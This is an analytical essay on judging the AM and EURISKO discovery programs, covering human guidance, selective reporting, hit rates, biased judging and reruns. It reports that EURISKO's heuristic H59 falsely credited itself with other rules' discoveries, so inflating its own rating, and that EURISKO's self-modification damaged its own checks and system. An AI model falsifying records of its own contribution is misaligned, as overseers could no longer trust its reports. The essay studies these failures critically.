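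If the Earth's distance from the Sun (D) and orbital period (P) are both set to 1, Mars has a D of 1.52 and a P of 1.88, and Jupiter has a D of 5.20 and a P of 11.86. D and P rise together, so BACON tried D/P, which falls from 1 for the Earth to 0.81 for Mars and 0.44 for Jupiter. Since D rises as D/P falls, BACON multiplied the two to get D²/P, which rises. It then multiplied D/P by D²/P to get D³/P², which is almost exactly 1 for all three planets.

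BACON carried out the steps itself, but a person had already chosen distance and period as the quantities to compare and supplied accurate figures for both. Someone choosing from dozens of astronomical measurements, many irrelevant or inaccurate, would have faced a much harder problem.

In the Traveller project, Lenat and his colleagues were involved at all five of Langley's points. Langley recommended that people help discovery programs in this way because the combination could produce good science. This is sensible if the aim is to get results, but it doesn't help in judging what a program can do by itself unless the people also record what they contributed.

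## What the reports and retellings left out

Even a complete record of who did what during a run would not show how unusual the run was. Judging that requires a hit rate, and selective reporting leaves out the number of tries. Designing one good circuit in ten tries is impressive, but a program that needs ten thousand tries may succeed only because it made so many. For a discovery program, the tries to count are the concepts it considered in a run, the runs its author made, and the subjects he tried it on.

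EURISKO's failures can be hard to see for three reasons that are easy to confuse. Lenat published many failures himself, which is the opposite of selective reporting, even if few readers remember them. He also made runs that he never described, so nobody can count what they produced. Other writers left out some facts that he had published, including facts about his own part in the work.

### How often EURISKO succeeded

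Lenat gives his fullest count for mathematics. In about 500 hours, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts, and 200 of them proved interesting. The program judged them first, and people later confirmed its judgement. Lenat does not say whether people disagreed with any of its high ratings, or whether anyone searched the other 800 for good concepts the program had missed.

Lenat also says that EURISKO spent roughly half its time on useful concepts, a quarter on awful ones, and a quarter on trying to make new heuristics and slots. Over 500 hours, that works out at well over an hour for each interesting concept and about ten minutes for each of the others, so EURISKO seems to have dropped its bad ideas fairly quickly. This estimate is rough because his time shares are for work that started from set theory, while the 500 hours also include number theory.

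The quarter of the time spent on heuristics and slots, 125 hours, produced 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. Lenat does not report how many heuristics EURISKO tried, but he says elsewhere in the paper that it defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. If that average held in mathematics, 7 slots would imply about 49 heuristics, of which fewer than a quarter were valuable.

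One heuristic that Lenat calls useful is that a program should usually look for a fast way to compute an inverse function if it will use that function even once. EURISKO formed this rule after finding that it could multiply numbers quickly but was slow to list all the ways of factorizing one. The advice is sensible but not really about numbers, which fits Lenat's admission that EURISKO found no powerful new heuristic specific to sets or numbers. Anyone who repeats the figure of 11 without that admission makes the mathematics sound more successful than Lenat did.

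In chip design, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, which Lenat thought was a suitable level of difficulty. At one in a billion, the problem would have been too hard for a computer of the 1980s, and at one in five, "one wouldn't need an AI program to find them". He reports a rate of one in five for mathematics, so by his own standard the mathematics was too easy to show much about EURISKO. He could reply that its heuristics had already chosen the thousand concepts, so the rate partly reflects good guidance. But the circuit candidates were also a selected group, because he counted only the plausible ones.

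The rate also depends on what counts as interesting. Lenat lists seven properties that could make a circuit worth saving, such as using less power, taking up less space or being easier to make. A circuit could qualify by being better in one respect even if slightly worse in others. If a circuit had a 1 in 3,500 chance of passing each of seven separate tests, about 1 in 500 circuits would pass at least one. A long list of ways to succeed therefore makes the hit rate look better, although an engineer could reasonably want any of these improvements.

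Lenat says the chip work took ten times as long as the fleet designs, or more than 10,000 hours. He doesn't say how many candidates EURISKO examined in that time. At one every ten minutes, it would have examined 60,000 candidates and found about 120 interesting circuits. At one a minute, the figures would be 600,000 and about 1,200. His 1983 paper describes only one device in any detail and refers readers to a separate article for the rest.

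The counts for the eight domains are very uneven:

| Domain | What Lenat counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sets and numbers | About 1,000 concepts considered, 200 interesting | Heuristics and slots tried |
| Chip design | One plausible candidate in 500 interesting | Candidates examined |
| Traveller fleets | 1,300 hours of work, two tournament wins | Designs and rules tried, and rules he deleted |
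| Lisp programming | About 200 common Lisp functions described to EURISKO | Code changes tried, and how many helped |
| Evolution | Nothing | Simulations with and without heuristics |
| Other games | Nothing | Games played and their results |
| Heuristics about heuristics | Nothing overall | New rules tried and kept |
| New kinds of slot | About one for every seven heuristics | Slots tried and dropped |

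EURISKO found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics in only two of these eight domains, Traveller and chip design. That is a respectable record for an experimental program, but someone who hears only about those two will think they were typical. There may also have been more than eight attempts. Lenat mentions a ninth domain, oil spills, but excludes it because the work relied more on EURISKO's underlying language than on EURISKO itself. He describes the domains other than Traveller, mathematics and Lisp as "large-scale applications", so he may also have tried and abandoned smaller ones.

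Lenat was more forthcoming about individual failures. EURISKO contained very general search methods, such as generating possibilities and testing them, but few of these produced a useful result. In the Lisp work, EURISKO identified which objects are atoms, Lisp's indivisible units, and then overwrote part of their contents, damaging the system it was running on. Lenat found this hard to prevent. These accounts show what could go wrong, but they don't include counts, so a reader can't tell how often such failures happened.

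### How Lenat chose AM's run

Lenat published a long record of one AM run and much less about the others. In his thesis, he called the list of 256 tasks "a single, better-than-average run" and added in a footnote that it was perhaps the best overall. He thus told readers that he chose the run because it went well, but not how many runs he chose it from. A run took about an hour of processor time and the whole project about 300 hours, so there can't have been many more than 300 full runs. There were probably far fewer, because writing and debugging the program also used processor time.

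Choosing the best run to report can make a rare success look typical. If each run of AM had only a 10% chance of reaching unique factorization, there would still be a 96% chance that at least one of thirty runs would reach it.

One of Lenat's experiments suggests that AM's main results were not this rare. When he gave all 115 starting concepts the same Worth, 200, instead of their original, differing values, AM wandered more and took about three times as long to reach each major discovery. But it made largely the same major discoveries as usual, in the usual order, and missed the same ones. Lenat could hardly have written this if AM reached arithmetic only occasionally. He withheld the detailed figures, however, because he thought they "would probably be more misleading than helpful". The experiment is good evidence that AM had a usual path, but it doesn't show how much its runs varied.

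It is also unclear whether the printed run was a single run. In the results chapter, Lenat says it took place in two stages because AM ran out of space. In an appendix, he says he made the same list by joining "a couple" of very good runs end to end, without splicing them to AM's advantage. The interruption hardly matters if the second stage continued from everything AM had learned in the first, but if it started again from the original concepts, the list shows more than AM achieved in one run. The list has 256 tasks, which is unusually long, since a typical run had about 200.

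The list in the results chapter also makes the run look tidier than it was. Five grouped entries cover 75 of the 256 tasks, mostly routine checks on operations AM had just created, and Lenat says he left out some of the more boring tasks altogether. The appendices contain a more detailed version of the list and a separate trace that he labels "unadulterated", so he was not hiding these tasks.

AM made its most original discoveries in runs other than its best one. One was the idea of studying numbers with unusually many divisors. Another came after Lenat added points, lines, angles and triangles to the starting concepts. AM then found a geometrical use for Goldbach's conjecture: any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles whose sizes are prime numbers. A right angle, for example, is 43 degrees plus 47 degrees. AM also found congruent and similar triangles in the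 geometry run. Lenat's list of achievements therefore combines several runs.

In the abstract of his thesis, Lenat writes that AM rediscovered "hundreds of common concepts" and theorems. Later he estimates that a run produced about 25 winners and 100 acceptable concepts, or 125 in all. To reach hundreds, he must have included theorems, added up several runs, or counted generously. He is much less flattering in his chapter evaluating AM, where he counts two moments of great insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection".

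Lenat also writes that all the discoveries in the thesis came from "totally unguided runs". But the printed list includes three tasks in which the person at the terminal gave AM a better method. These methods were for finding square roots, all the factorizations of a number, and a number's divisors. AM received the last two shortly before it defined the primes at task 149.

AM had already defined all three operations and found examples of each, so the person didn't give it the ideas. But AM's own methods were slow and every task had a limited time budget, so the person's faster method gave AM more examples in which to notice a pattern. AM might have found the same patterns without this help, but the printed run can't show whether it would have. EURISKO's later rule about finding fast ways to compute inverse functions addressed the same difficulty without a person supplying the method.

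Lenat also made guided runs that he did not describe in detail. He says that by guiding AM he could get it to make a few discoveries it would otherwise have missed. One was the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which AM never defined on its own.

### The Stanford review

The best evidence about undescribed runs of EURISKO would come from people who worked near it. Hayes-Roth wrote the three-page *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* in May 1983. Stanford's catalogue lists Michael Genesereth and Edward Feigenbaum as contributors. The document is in Feigenbaum's papers, in a folder of project reviews from the Heuristic Programming Project, the Stanford group that gave Lenat some of his computing facilities.

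The review was probably routine, since it is in the last of four folders of such reviews from 1981 to 1983. Its existence doesn't suggest that anyone doubted EURISKO's results. But a colleague writing for other members of the group had less need than Lenat to make the project attractive to outsiders, and she may have known about work he never published.

### What later writers changed

Most of the changes in later retellings concern how much Lenat did, and his own wording made them easy to make. In the abstract of his 1983 paper, Lenat writes that the project's powerful new concepts, designs and heuristics "were indeed discovered mechanically". He doesn't mention his morning selection of heuristics or the 60/40 split until the middle of the paper, and elsewhere he often writes simply that EURISKO won. Someone who read only the abstract would have had no reason to suspect that a person had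 done so much.

Johnson's 1984 article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation keeps a surprising amount of this. It quotes the 60/40 split and Lenat's statement that neither he nor the program could have won alone. But it makes Lenat's part sound smaller. Lenat had written that every morning he removed heuristics he considered "invalid or undesirable" and rewarded those he understood and liked. In Johnson's account, he was only "occasionally helping the process", by favouring promising ideas and removing errors. The difference matters because removing rules that one person finds undesirable can change the direction of the search, even if correcting errors need not affect it much.

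Johnson also shortened a quotation from Lenat in a way that changes its meaning. Lenat credited EURISKO with all the innovative designs and design rules, then added in brackets that these were loopholes in the game's rules. Johnson replaced the bracketed words with an ellipsis. He then described what EURISKO had learned as expertise, made up of "reliable guides to the way the world works". Lenat had said almost the opposite, that most of the findings concerned details of the game's rules and not the real world. Johnson may only have wanted a shorter quotation, but he left out Lenat's main warning about what the win meant.

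He also left out that Lenat had given EURISKO a conventional fleet to start from, and that the fleet that came second in 1981 was similar to the winner. Without the second fact, the winning design seems like something no human player had thought of.

Johnson also reports that EURISKO could modify parts of its own code to make them more efficient, but leaves out Lenat's report that such changes were mostly useless or harmful, with occasional improvements. Johnson credits EURISKO with a new memory cell for computer chips, which was probably the flip-flop from the team's early systematic searches. If so, it is weak evidence for EURISKO's heuristics.

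Johnson did include some unflattering details, though. He reports AM's falling hit rate and ends with the heuristic that credited itself with other rules' discoveries. He also notes Lenat's remark that the memory cell would work best on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half-twist, which is an impractical shape for a chip.

Another retelling credits both Lenat and EURISKO but leaves out how much each contributed. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet*, Nick's post about the Traveller contest, quotes a passage from *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology. Drexler writes that "Lenat and EURISKO" entered the tournament together. He also repeats Lenat's point that nobody connected with the program had played the game before, which makes it easy to assume that Lenat could have contributed very little.

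A forum thread called *Rules and Game Conventions* reproduces a later popular account, in which Lenat "decided to feed his program the rules". That description makes the preparation sound like copying out a rulebook and leaves out the 146 units that he and his colleagues wrote by hand.

### How EURISKO won in 1982

Retellings of the second tournament differ on how EURISKO won and who deserves the credit. Lenat's main paper on EURISKO and Johnson's article emphasise the general heuristics that survived the change of rules.

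Players also tell a story in which the fleet destroyed its own damaged ships. In the forum thread that Pete started, one player says it is "on record" that the fleet did this to avoid penalties. Neither the main EURISKO paper nor Johnson's article includes the story, but Lenat's companion paper of the same year mentions such a ship, so later writers did not invent it.

Pete tried to work out why this would have helped, though he called his explanation speculation and said he was probably wrong. He suggested that the organisers had introduced some measure of the whole fleet's agility, and that the more agile fleet could choose whether to fight at long or short range. If the slowest ship set the fleet's agility, one damaged ship could hold back fifty fast ones, and sinking it would restore the advantage. This is plausible, but a reader who saw it without Pete's warnings could easily mistake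 it for a report of what happened.

Reusing general rules is some evidence that EURISKO learned, whereas winning by sinking its own ships would show mainly that EURISKO or Lenat had found another loophole. Both accounts could be true, but Lenat does not present the self-sinking ship as the reason for the victory. A retelling that credits the win to this more entertaining trick leaves out his best evidence of learning.

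EURISKO's undefeated record also covers only two contests, because Lenat stopped competing after the second. In the 1983 paper he was looking forward to that July's contest, for which the organisers planned to ban drop tanks and make other changes that would force a complete redesign. He joked that the program might have "arrived" when it first failed to win. He later told Johnson that the organisers had asked him not to return and had threatened to end the tournaments if he won again. Johnson wrote that EURISKO "retired undefeated", though by Lenat's account he did not choose to stop while he was ahead. Either way, the heuristics were never tested in a third contest.

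## How to tell a discovery from a suggestive output

EURISKO's fleets competed in a tournament, which produced a winner regardless of what anyone thought of them. AM's mathematics never faced a test like that, so its reputation depends on how people interpret its output. Lenat counted a concept as discovered if AM had singled it out, for instance by writing a definition, and had rated it worth investigating. Under this definition, whether something is a discovery depends only on AM's own actions and ratings. Most readers also want the output to mean what its name suggests and to be valuable by some standard other than AM's.

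### What AM printed and what people added

AM's best-known results differ in how much a person had to add. For primes, AM sorted numbers by how many divisors they had and found 24 with exactly two. It had no conjecture about them yet but marked them for more study. Lenat explains in a note that AM was using the concept of a doubleton, a set with two elements, and that he translated this as the number 2.

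AM then found 11 numbers with three divisors. It took one, 49, looked up which other concepts it belonged to (odd numbers and perfect squares), and tested both on the other ten. All of them were perfect squares, but not all were odd. Their square roots had two divisors each, and at that point the person at the terminal told AM to call numbers with two divisors "Primes".

Naming the primes did not change AM's definition of them, which was correct, and AM had found a reason to rate them as interesting. At that moment it rated the numbers with three divisors even higher, at 700 against 600, but the person named only the primes. Anyone who knows number theory can see that primes are central to the subject and that numbers with three divisors are just the squares of primes, but AM's ratings did not yet reflect this.

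AM needed less help with unique factorization, for which the user supplied only the theorem's usual name. AM looked at all the ways of writing 12 as a product and proposed 13 conjectures. Two held for all 26 numbers it had examples for, including the conjecture that every number has at least one bag of prime factors. AM then studied these bags and, after excluding 0 and 1, conjectured that "Each number >1 is the product of a unique bag of primes". This is the theorem, but AM did not prove it and based it on about twenty numbers.

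AM then printed, "I suspect that this conjecture may be very useful." Lenat explains that this apparent judgement came from a general rule. Whenever AM created a concept by looking for extreme outputs of an operation, the rule attached a note to the concept. The note rated conjectures linking the concept to that operation or its inverse as natural, interesting and probably useful. AM had found primes by looking at divisors, so the note covered any conjecture about primes and multiplication. The trivial fact that the product of two primes is never prime would therefore have earned the same praise.

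The rule also counted against AM's most famous result, Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture is about adding primes, so the note did not cover it, and Lenat reports that AM suspected it would be useless. It is also the result that depends the most on the reader's interpretation. Bundy noticed that the printed examples show only that even numbers are sums of some number of primes, and a reader who knows the conjecture adds the condition that the number is two.

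A less famous case has a similar gap. Lenat credits AM with discovering prime pairs, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. He describes AM restricting addition to primes, which gives the cases where one prime plus another equals a third. Getting from there to prime pairs requires noticing that two odd numbers have an even sum, so one of the two primes added must be 2, as in 2 + 11 = 13. Lenat gives this step in a footnote. If AM didn't also take this step, it produced only the restricted form of addition from which Lenat derived prime pairs.

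Knowing the answer also affects how people judge a program's mistakes. Lenat says AM made a false start when it investigated numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way, and he criticises it for ignoring the ways of splitting a number into smaller ones. Both judgements are reasonable, but they rely on centuries of number theory. Nobody could have judged AM's work this way in an unexplored field, so a rediscovery mostly shows how well a program's results match established knowledge.

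The transcript encourages this kind of reading. Lenat "touched up" some of the wording and warned that most of AM's phrases were fixed tokens. The excerpt also starts at task 65 and omits several later tasks that don't lead towards the famous results, although Lenat considered about half of them interesting in themselves. A reader therefore sees AM move fairly directly towards results that only the person who prepared the excerpt knew were coming.

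One of Lenat's experiments shows how unreliable an observer's impression can be. Lenat had AM alternate between the best task on its agenda and one chosen at random. This only halved AM's speed, but he writes that it "totally destroys its credibility as a rational researcher" in the eyes of the user. Observers were responding largely to the order of the tasks, which made AM look purposeful, and changing that order can affect their impression much more than it affects the results.

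### Why the program's own ratings cannot decide

The program's ratings are not a good substitute for a reader's judgment, because AM considered a reason good only if one of its heuristics rated it as good. A high rating therefore shows that a result fits Lenat's rules about what is interesting, and the experiment was partly meant to test whether those rules are any good.

EURISKO's ratings were better in principle because they changed with experience. The Worth of energy guns fell when ships that carried them kept losing. But the program could still misidentify the cause. From these losses it formed a rule against having many weapons that can't hit anything at one of the game's two ranges. Lenat says the main problem with energy guns was actually that armour stopped them, but that the rule was good anyway. EURISKO's ratings could reflect the losses, but a person had to recognise that the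 rule was good even though the explanation behind it was wrong.

H59, the heuristic that listed itself as a discoverer of other rules' conjectures, shows a more serious problem. EURISKO raised a rule's Worth when the rule had helped to find something valuable, which is sensible if the record of which rules helped is accurate. H59 made that record false, and EURISKO then correctly calculated a rating of 999 from it. Nobody could have found the fault by checking the arithmetic, and Lenat and his colleagues found it only by watching closely what H59 did.

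Lenat's protected core of code kept the heuristics from changing his safeguards, but it could not guarantee that the records were accurate. A heuristic that creates something has to be able to record that it did so, and the same permission lets it write false entries.

The MyCreator slots are useful evidence of who found what, but they are weakened by coming from the same system in which H59 gave itself credit. They can also mislead when nobody has tampered with them. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) prints some of EURISKO's records for circuit devices. The unit for a typical device lists Lenat as its creator, but another slot records that EURISKO suggested making it by copying and editing the unit for a typical ship. A single name can't show that Lenat made the unit and that at least part of the idea came from EURISKO.

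To count EURISKO's discoveries from these slots, someone would have to check the slots against a record that the heuristics could not change, such as dated backup copies or a log outside the program. Even then, an accurate creator slot would show only where a unit came from, not whether the concept was worth anything.

### Checks from outside the program

An outside check supports only the claim it tested, and it is most convincing when the result doesn't depend on the opinion of someone who wanted the program to succeed. By that standard, the Lisp bug is the most convincing case, although it is the smallest claim. The circuit device comes next, and the value of a contest win as evidence depends on the contest.

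EURISKO suggested running Lisp's fast equality test, EQ, before the slower one, EQUAL. If EQ shows that two references point to the same object, there is no need to compare their contents. A good version of EQUAL should already use this shortcut, but the existing one was needlessly slow when its two inputs were the same object, so adding EQ saved time. Lenat reports that this was a bug in Interlisp-D, his version of Lisp, and that it was fixed immediately.

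This is strong evidence because we can measure whether the change saved time, and the language's maintainers had no reason to repair something that worked. But EURISKO did not identify what it had found as a bug. It had a general rule about making tests faster, and people worked out why the change helped. The episode shows that EURISKO could make a useful suggestion that its author did not expect, but it is very little evidence of whether the program could build a new theory.

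The claim about circuits is larger. Lenat and his colleagues William Sutherland, a computer scientist, and James Gibbons, an electronics expert, described a circuit as a three-dimensional arrangement of tiles. Some tiles were metal, and others were n-doped or p-doped silicon, which contains impurities that let it carry current in one of two ways. A "channel" tile between two n-doped tiles connected them if a metal tile above or below it had a high voltage, and one between two p-doped tiles connected them if the voltage was low.

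The device that made EURISKO's name in this field has one channel tile in the middle, with metal above and below it. On its four sides are two n tiles and two p tiles. Anyone can check what it does from the rules for tiles:

| Upper metal | Lower metal | n tiles connected (OR) | p tiles connected (NAND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No | Yes |
| Low | High | Yes | Yes |
| High | Low | Yes | Yes |
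| High | High | Yes | No |

The n tiles are connected if at least one input is high (OR), and the p tiles are connected unless both are high (NAND). The table shows that the design works on paper, but not that anyone can build it, that it was new, or that EURISKO deserves the credit.

Lenat and colleagues write that Gibbons "proved" the design in April 1982 by making the devices in his laboratory. This is much better evidence than a simulation. But Gibbons was one of the researchers on the project, so an engineer who wanted to rely on the device would need measurements, preferably from another laboratory.

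The evidence for novelty is weaker. The three researchers write that before they saw the design it was "extremely unintuitive" that such a device was possible. One of them had made the first chips of this kind, so his surprise is some evidence. But it can't replace a search of patents and earlier papers, and novelty is fairly easy in a field where only a few people work. EURISKO also proposed a device that Gibbons had already invented and used in an inverter, a circuit that turns a high voltage into a low one and the reverse. This shows that the program could find useful designs, but also that a design new to EURISKO might already be known in the field.

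Gibbons's contribution is the hardest to separate from EURISKO's. The well-known devices that EURISKO found first are not evidence of discovery, because the team had chosen building blocks that would produce them. The tile experiments gave the program more to do, but the new device depends on having both kinds of current in the same tile, and the team had supplied a channel material that could carry both. EURISKO found the arrangement by using a rule about making things more symmetric. It already had that rule from other domains, so nobody had written it to produce this circuit.

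The article also includes a comparison that Lenat left out of his main paper on EURISKO. Without heuristics, the program made a small device every 0.9 seconds, and about one in 10,000 was valuable. With about a hundred heuristics, it took 30 seconds per device, and about one in ten was valuable. On these figures, the program averaged one valuable device every two and a half hours without heuristics and one every five minutes with them, about thirty times faster. This is some of the best evidence that the heuristics helped.

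The figures are not very reliable, though. The high rate seems to come largely from the first dozen devices. The team considered six of these exceptionally valuable, and one of the six appears to be Gibbons's existing design. Elsewhere in the article, the rate without heuristics is below one in a billion, but even 5,000 hours at 0.9 seconds per device would produce only 20 million devices, far too few to establish such a low rate. Lenat's 1983 figure for interesting devices was one in 500. The three rates probably use different standards for a good device, so they can't be compared.

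EURISKO also reported that an arrangement of tiles was a flip-flop, or one-bit memory cell, but it did not work as one. The team laid the design out with ceramic shower tiles and found the reason. While modifying its own code, EURISKO had introduced a bug in the part that checked which tiles were next to each other, so it treated the two ends of the device as if they touched, with one end upside down. This probably explains Lenat's remark to Johnson about the Möbius strip, which is made by joining the ends of a strip with a half-twist.

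The same article's opening summary lists a "very compact" flip-flop among the results without mentioning the bug. It is probably the same device. If so, the summary reports a success where the full article describes an error that EURISKO caused in its own testing.

### What a contest can show

A contest avoids much of this, because an opponent has no reason to be generous. But the result means little unless the reader knows the conditions of the contest. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved partly by playing against itself. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom publicity described as one of the country's leading players. The win became famous and convinced many people that the program had mastered the game. Nealey won a rematch the following year, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury,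 who were competing for the world championship.

The 1962 game was a real win, and a program that had taught itself to play that well was a considerable achievement. But one game can't show how good a player is, especially if the opponent's strength is uncertain. The later matches were a much better test of the program's strength because they had more games and opponents of known strength.

EURISKO's two national wins are better evidence than a single game, though the tournaments tested Lenat as well as the program. The circuit article says that Lenat noticed the value of the lifeboat, which EURISKO had not fully recognised. It also reports a third win, at a regional tournament in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 1982. The organisers announced a dozen rule changes a couple of days beforehand, so this win is further evidence that the design rules transferred. But Lenat and colleagues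 don't identify the opponents or say how many there were, so it is hard to tell how strong the fleet had to be to win.

### Why a careful judge can still be wrong most of the time

Most outputs can't be tested by timing them, running an experiment or playing them against an opponent, so somebody has to judge whether they are any good. Suppose that one candidate in 500 is good, which was Lenat's figure for circuits, and that a judge recognises every good candidate and wrongly approves only 1% of the others. The 1% is an assumption, but an error rate that low would be impressive for a person judging unfamiliar ideas.

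Out of 50,000 candidates, 100 are good and 49,900 are not. The judge approves all 100 good ones and 499 of the others:

100 / (100 + 499) ≈ 0.17

The judge is right about 99% of the candidates, but there are so many bad ones that only about one approved candidate in six is good. People will hear only about the approved ones. To make even half of those good, the judge would have to cut its error rate from 1% to 0.2%.

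In a domain where one candidate in five is good, the same judge would approve 200 good candidates and 8 bad ones out of 1,000, so 96% of the approved candidates would be good. A list of approved results can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many candidates there were and how common the good ones were.

A second judge can help a lot. If the second judge also wrongly approves 1% of bad candidates, and the two make their mistakes independently, only about five of the 499 would get past both, and about 95% of the remaining candidates would be good. But two people who both know the famous answer, or who both hope the program works, will probably make many of the same mistakes, so a second opinion will add much less.

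### Blind judging and criteria set in advance

Blind judging makes shared mistakes less likely by hiding where each candidate came from. A judge could have blindly compared AM's definitions with random ones and some from a textbook, all unnamed and in the same notation. The textbook definitions would have shown how highly the judge rated concepts of known value.

This wouldn't completely solve the problem of rediscovery, because a mathematician will recognise the numbers with two divisors in almost any notation. It would work better for AM's less familiar concepts, and the program's claim to originality depends on those.

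Another safeguard is to decide what counts as success before the run. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, did this with FERMAT, a system that builds up definitions and conjectures much as AM did. For number theory, they took 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook. The program got one point for each item it reached and nothing for anything else. This made it possible to compare different ways of judging interest:

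| How the program chose what to develop | Average items found per run, starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.4 |
| By preferring concepts that take few steps to build | 8.6 |
| By the best scoring programs that a language model wrote and improved | 24.0 |

AM never had a test like the comparison with random choice, which shows that a good measure of interest can help a great deal. But the test scores concepts against a fixed list from a textbook, so it can measure only rediscovery. A brilliant concept that wasn't on the list would score zero. The language model that wrote the scoring programs had also almost certainly been trained on text about elementary number theory. Even the best scoring programs rated equality too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements, a problem Lenat would have recognized.

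In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) compared measures of interest with mathematicians' choices. Contributors to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, list some theorems as main results, include some in lists of important theorems, and refer to some by name. Gangloff tried to predict these choices from properties of each theorem, such as proof length and the number of earlier results it builds on. Given a listed main result and an unlisted theorem from the same area, his method ranks the main result higher 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

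A language model given only the theorem statements scored 76% on the same test, and combining the two methods raised the score to 81%. To check whether his methods just relied on memorized famous results, Gangloff also tested them on 1,418 papers that appeared after the release of the language models he used. The task was to predict which results each paper would state in its introduction. The methods did better on these papers than on older ones, so memorization of the papers can't explain their success.

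Gangloff found hindsight harder to remove. He had a language model write dull variations on 1,467 results that mathematicians had singled out, then tested whether his method could pick the original. It first succeeded 62% of the time, against 26% for guessing. But most of this success came from the text before each result, written by someone who knew what was coming. Without those clues, the method picked the original only 33% of the time, against 21% for guessing. Lenat's edited excerpt gives readers of AM's output a similar clue.

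The method also did worse on definitions than on theorems. It ranked important definitions above others only 61% of the time, while ranking definitions by how much people later used them did so 68% of the time. Most of what AM produced was definitions. If their value depends on what people later do with them, neither AM's ratings nor an expert's first impression could have settled which ones were important.

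A ranking that is right about 80% of the time can help someone decide what to read first. But it is far too inaccurate to confirm discoveries when only one candidate in 500 is good, so people who know the subject still have to make the final judgement.

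## Rebuilding and rerunning the programs

Experts can judge whether a result is good, but finding out which part of a program produced it requires changing the program and running it again. Lenat did this with AM while writing his thesis, at first as a break from the writing. He warned that his experiments were few and incomplete, but they are some of the best evidence of where AM's performance came from.

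### What Lenat's tests of AM showed

Lenat had set the Worth of each of AM's 115 starting concepts by hand. When he made them all equal, AM found much the same things, about three times more slowly, which suggests that the hand-set values were not what led it to arithmetic. Lenat reports that the delay shrank as the run went on. After about a thousand tasks, many concepts had roughly the same Worths as they reached in a normal run.

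He then held the Worths of the starting concepts fixed, and the delay still shrank, because AM soon worked mostly on concepts it had created. The delay grew, to a factor of about five, only when he fixed the Worths of new concepts too. Lenat's starting numbers therefore mostly saved time, and AM relied more on the ratings it worked out for its own concepts. This is evidence against human steering through the starting numbers, but not against other kinds of steering.

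The order of the tasks mattered more. AM ran three times slower when it chose at random from the top twenty tasks, and it would have slowed down more if it had not given low-priority tasks so little time. In Lenat's harshest test, AM chose at random from the whole agenda, never discarded a task, and started with equal Worths. The agenda grew to about 500 tasks, and AM slowed down by a factor of at least a hundred or so.

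A random choice from 500 tasks falls in the top twenty only 4% of the time. If only those twenty led to discoveries, AM would be 25 times slower than when it chose among the twenty, or about 75 times slower than normal. The size of the agenda could therefore explain most of the slowdown. But the agenda may have affected only how soon AM found things, not what it could find. Lenat predicted that enough processors working on every task at once would make the big discoveries faster.

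Another test ignored the ratings of the reasons for a task and gave each reason 100 points. AM began with more daring tasks than usual, but tasks with several weak reasons soon outranked those with one good reason. AM never checked the examples of its concepts, because the tasks for doing so had only one or two reasons each. Lenat had expected the change to make little difference. The ratings clearly contained useful information, most of which he had supplied when he wrote the heuristics that produced them.

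Removing the concept of Equality did the most damage. Without it, AM never reached numbers and spent its time producing dull results about different kinds of lists and sets. Lenat also tried adding the Cartesian product, which pairs every element of one set with every element of another. A set of three and a set of four give twelve pairs, so this operation is very close to multiplication. AM first found multiplication through it, rated multiplication even higher than usual when other routes also led there, and spent more time on it.

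Lenat concluded that AM was "minimally competent" and could perhaps advance along only one or two main lines. Later in the thesis he was more positive, because AM could reach several concepts in more than one way. For example, it also found the primes by noticing that every number above 1 is a sum of smaller numbers but not every number is a product of smaller ones. He admitted that AM's discovery of numbers themselves was fragile. If deleting one of the 115 starting concepts can remove all of arithmetic, much of the credit for arithmetic must go to the choice of those concepts.

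The geometry experiment is the best evidence in the thesis for the heuristics. Lenat added the geometric concepts in about two days and wrote no new heuristics for them. AM still found similar triangles, and it kept rediscovering a relation that Lenat called "timberline", which holds when two triangles share an angle and the sides opposite it are parallel. The general rules therefore did not merely encode number theory. But this was one experiment in another branch of mathematics, with definitions again written in Lisp, so it doesn't show how much of AM's success came from the heuristics and how much from the notation.

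### The test that Lenat did not run

Lenat discussed removing heuristics from AM but never did it systematically. He expected to learn little, because he had added some heuristics to fix particular problems and AM had never used others. Each trial would also have taken an hour or two of processor time.

Because many of AM's rules shared blocks of code, Lenat couldn't easily record how often each one acted or what resulted. It is therefore unclear how he later got his figures for the number of heuristics used in each discovery. He may have worked them out by hand from printouts or changed the program after finishing the thesis.

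Removing all the heuristics would have shown nothing, because they supplied AM's moves and without them it would "just sit there". Lenat suggested rewriting AM so that a separate generator produced every concept the notation allowed and the heuristics only ruled some of them out. Switching the heuristics off would then show what a blind search found. Once the generator existed, this comparison would have been simple to run, and it would have tested the notation explanation directly.

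### Haase's Cyrano

Haase built the first version of Cyrano almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and EURISKO. Like EURISKO, it stored concepts as units, in a language designed for defining new kinds of slot. Haase calls this version a partial reimplementation. Working on it led him to his theory of discovery as a cycle, and he then redesigned Cyrano around that theory.

In the new version, every concept was either a type, meaning a test that some things pass and others fail, or a mapping from one type to another. When Cyrano made a new type, it worked out how the type related to existing ones and ran the rules attached to it. Old and new concepts had the same form, which was supposed to let the program use the results of each round of discovery in the next.

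Haase's biggest change was to the Canonize operation. AM had turned every list of five things into the same bag of five Ts, whereas Cyrano defined the class of all lists with five elements. It could then carry existing operations over to these classes, so that joining two lists became adding two numbers. Haase expected Canonize to work again on the numbers.

That was still a hope in March 1987. Haase writes that Cyrano had not advanced far enough to show how it should choose among possible abstractions, and he doesn't list any concepts that it rediscovered. He had already added a method that tested a way of dividing things into classes on a random sample and dropped it if the classes overlapped too much. Building Cyrano had helped him find a plausible fault to explain why AM stopped, but the program at this stage didn't show that fixing the fault would have kept AM going.

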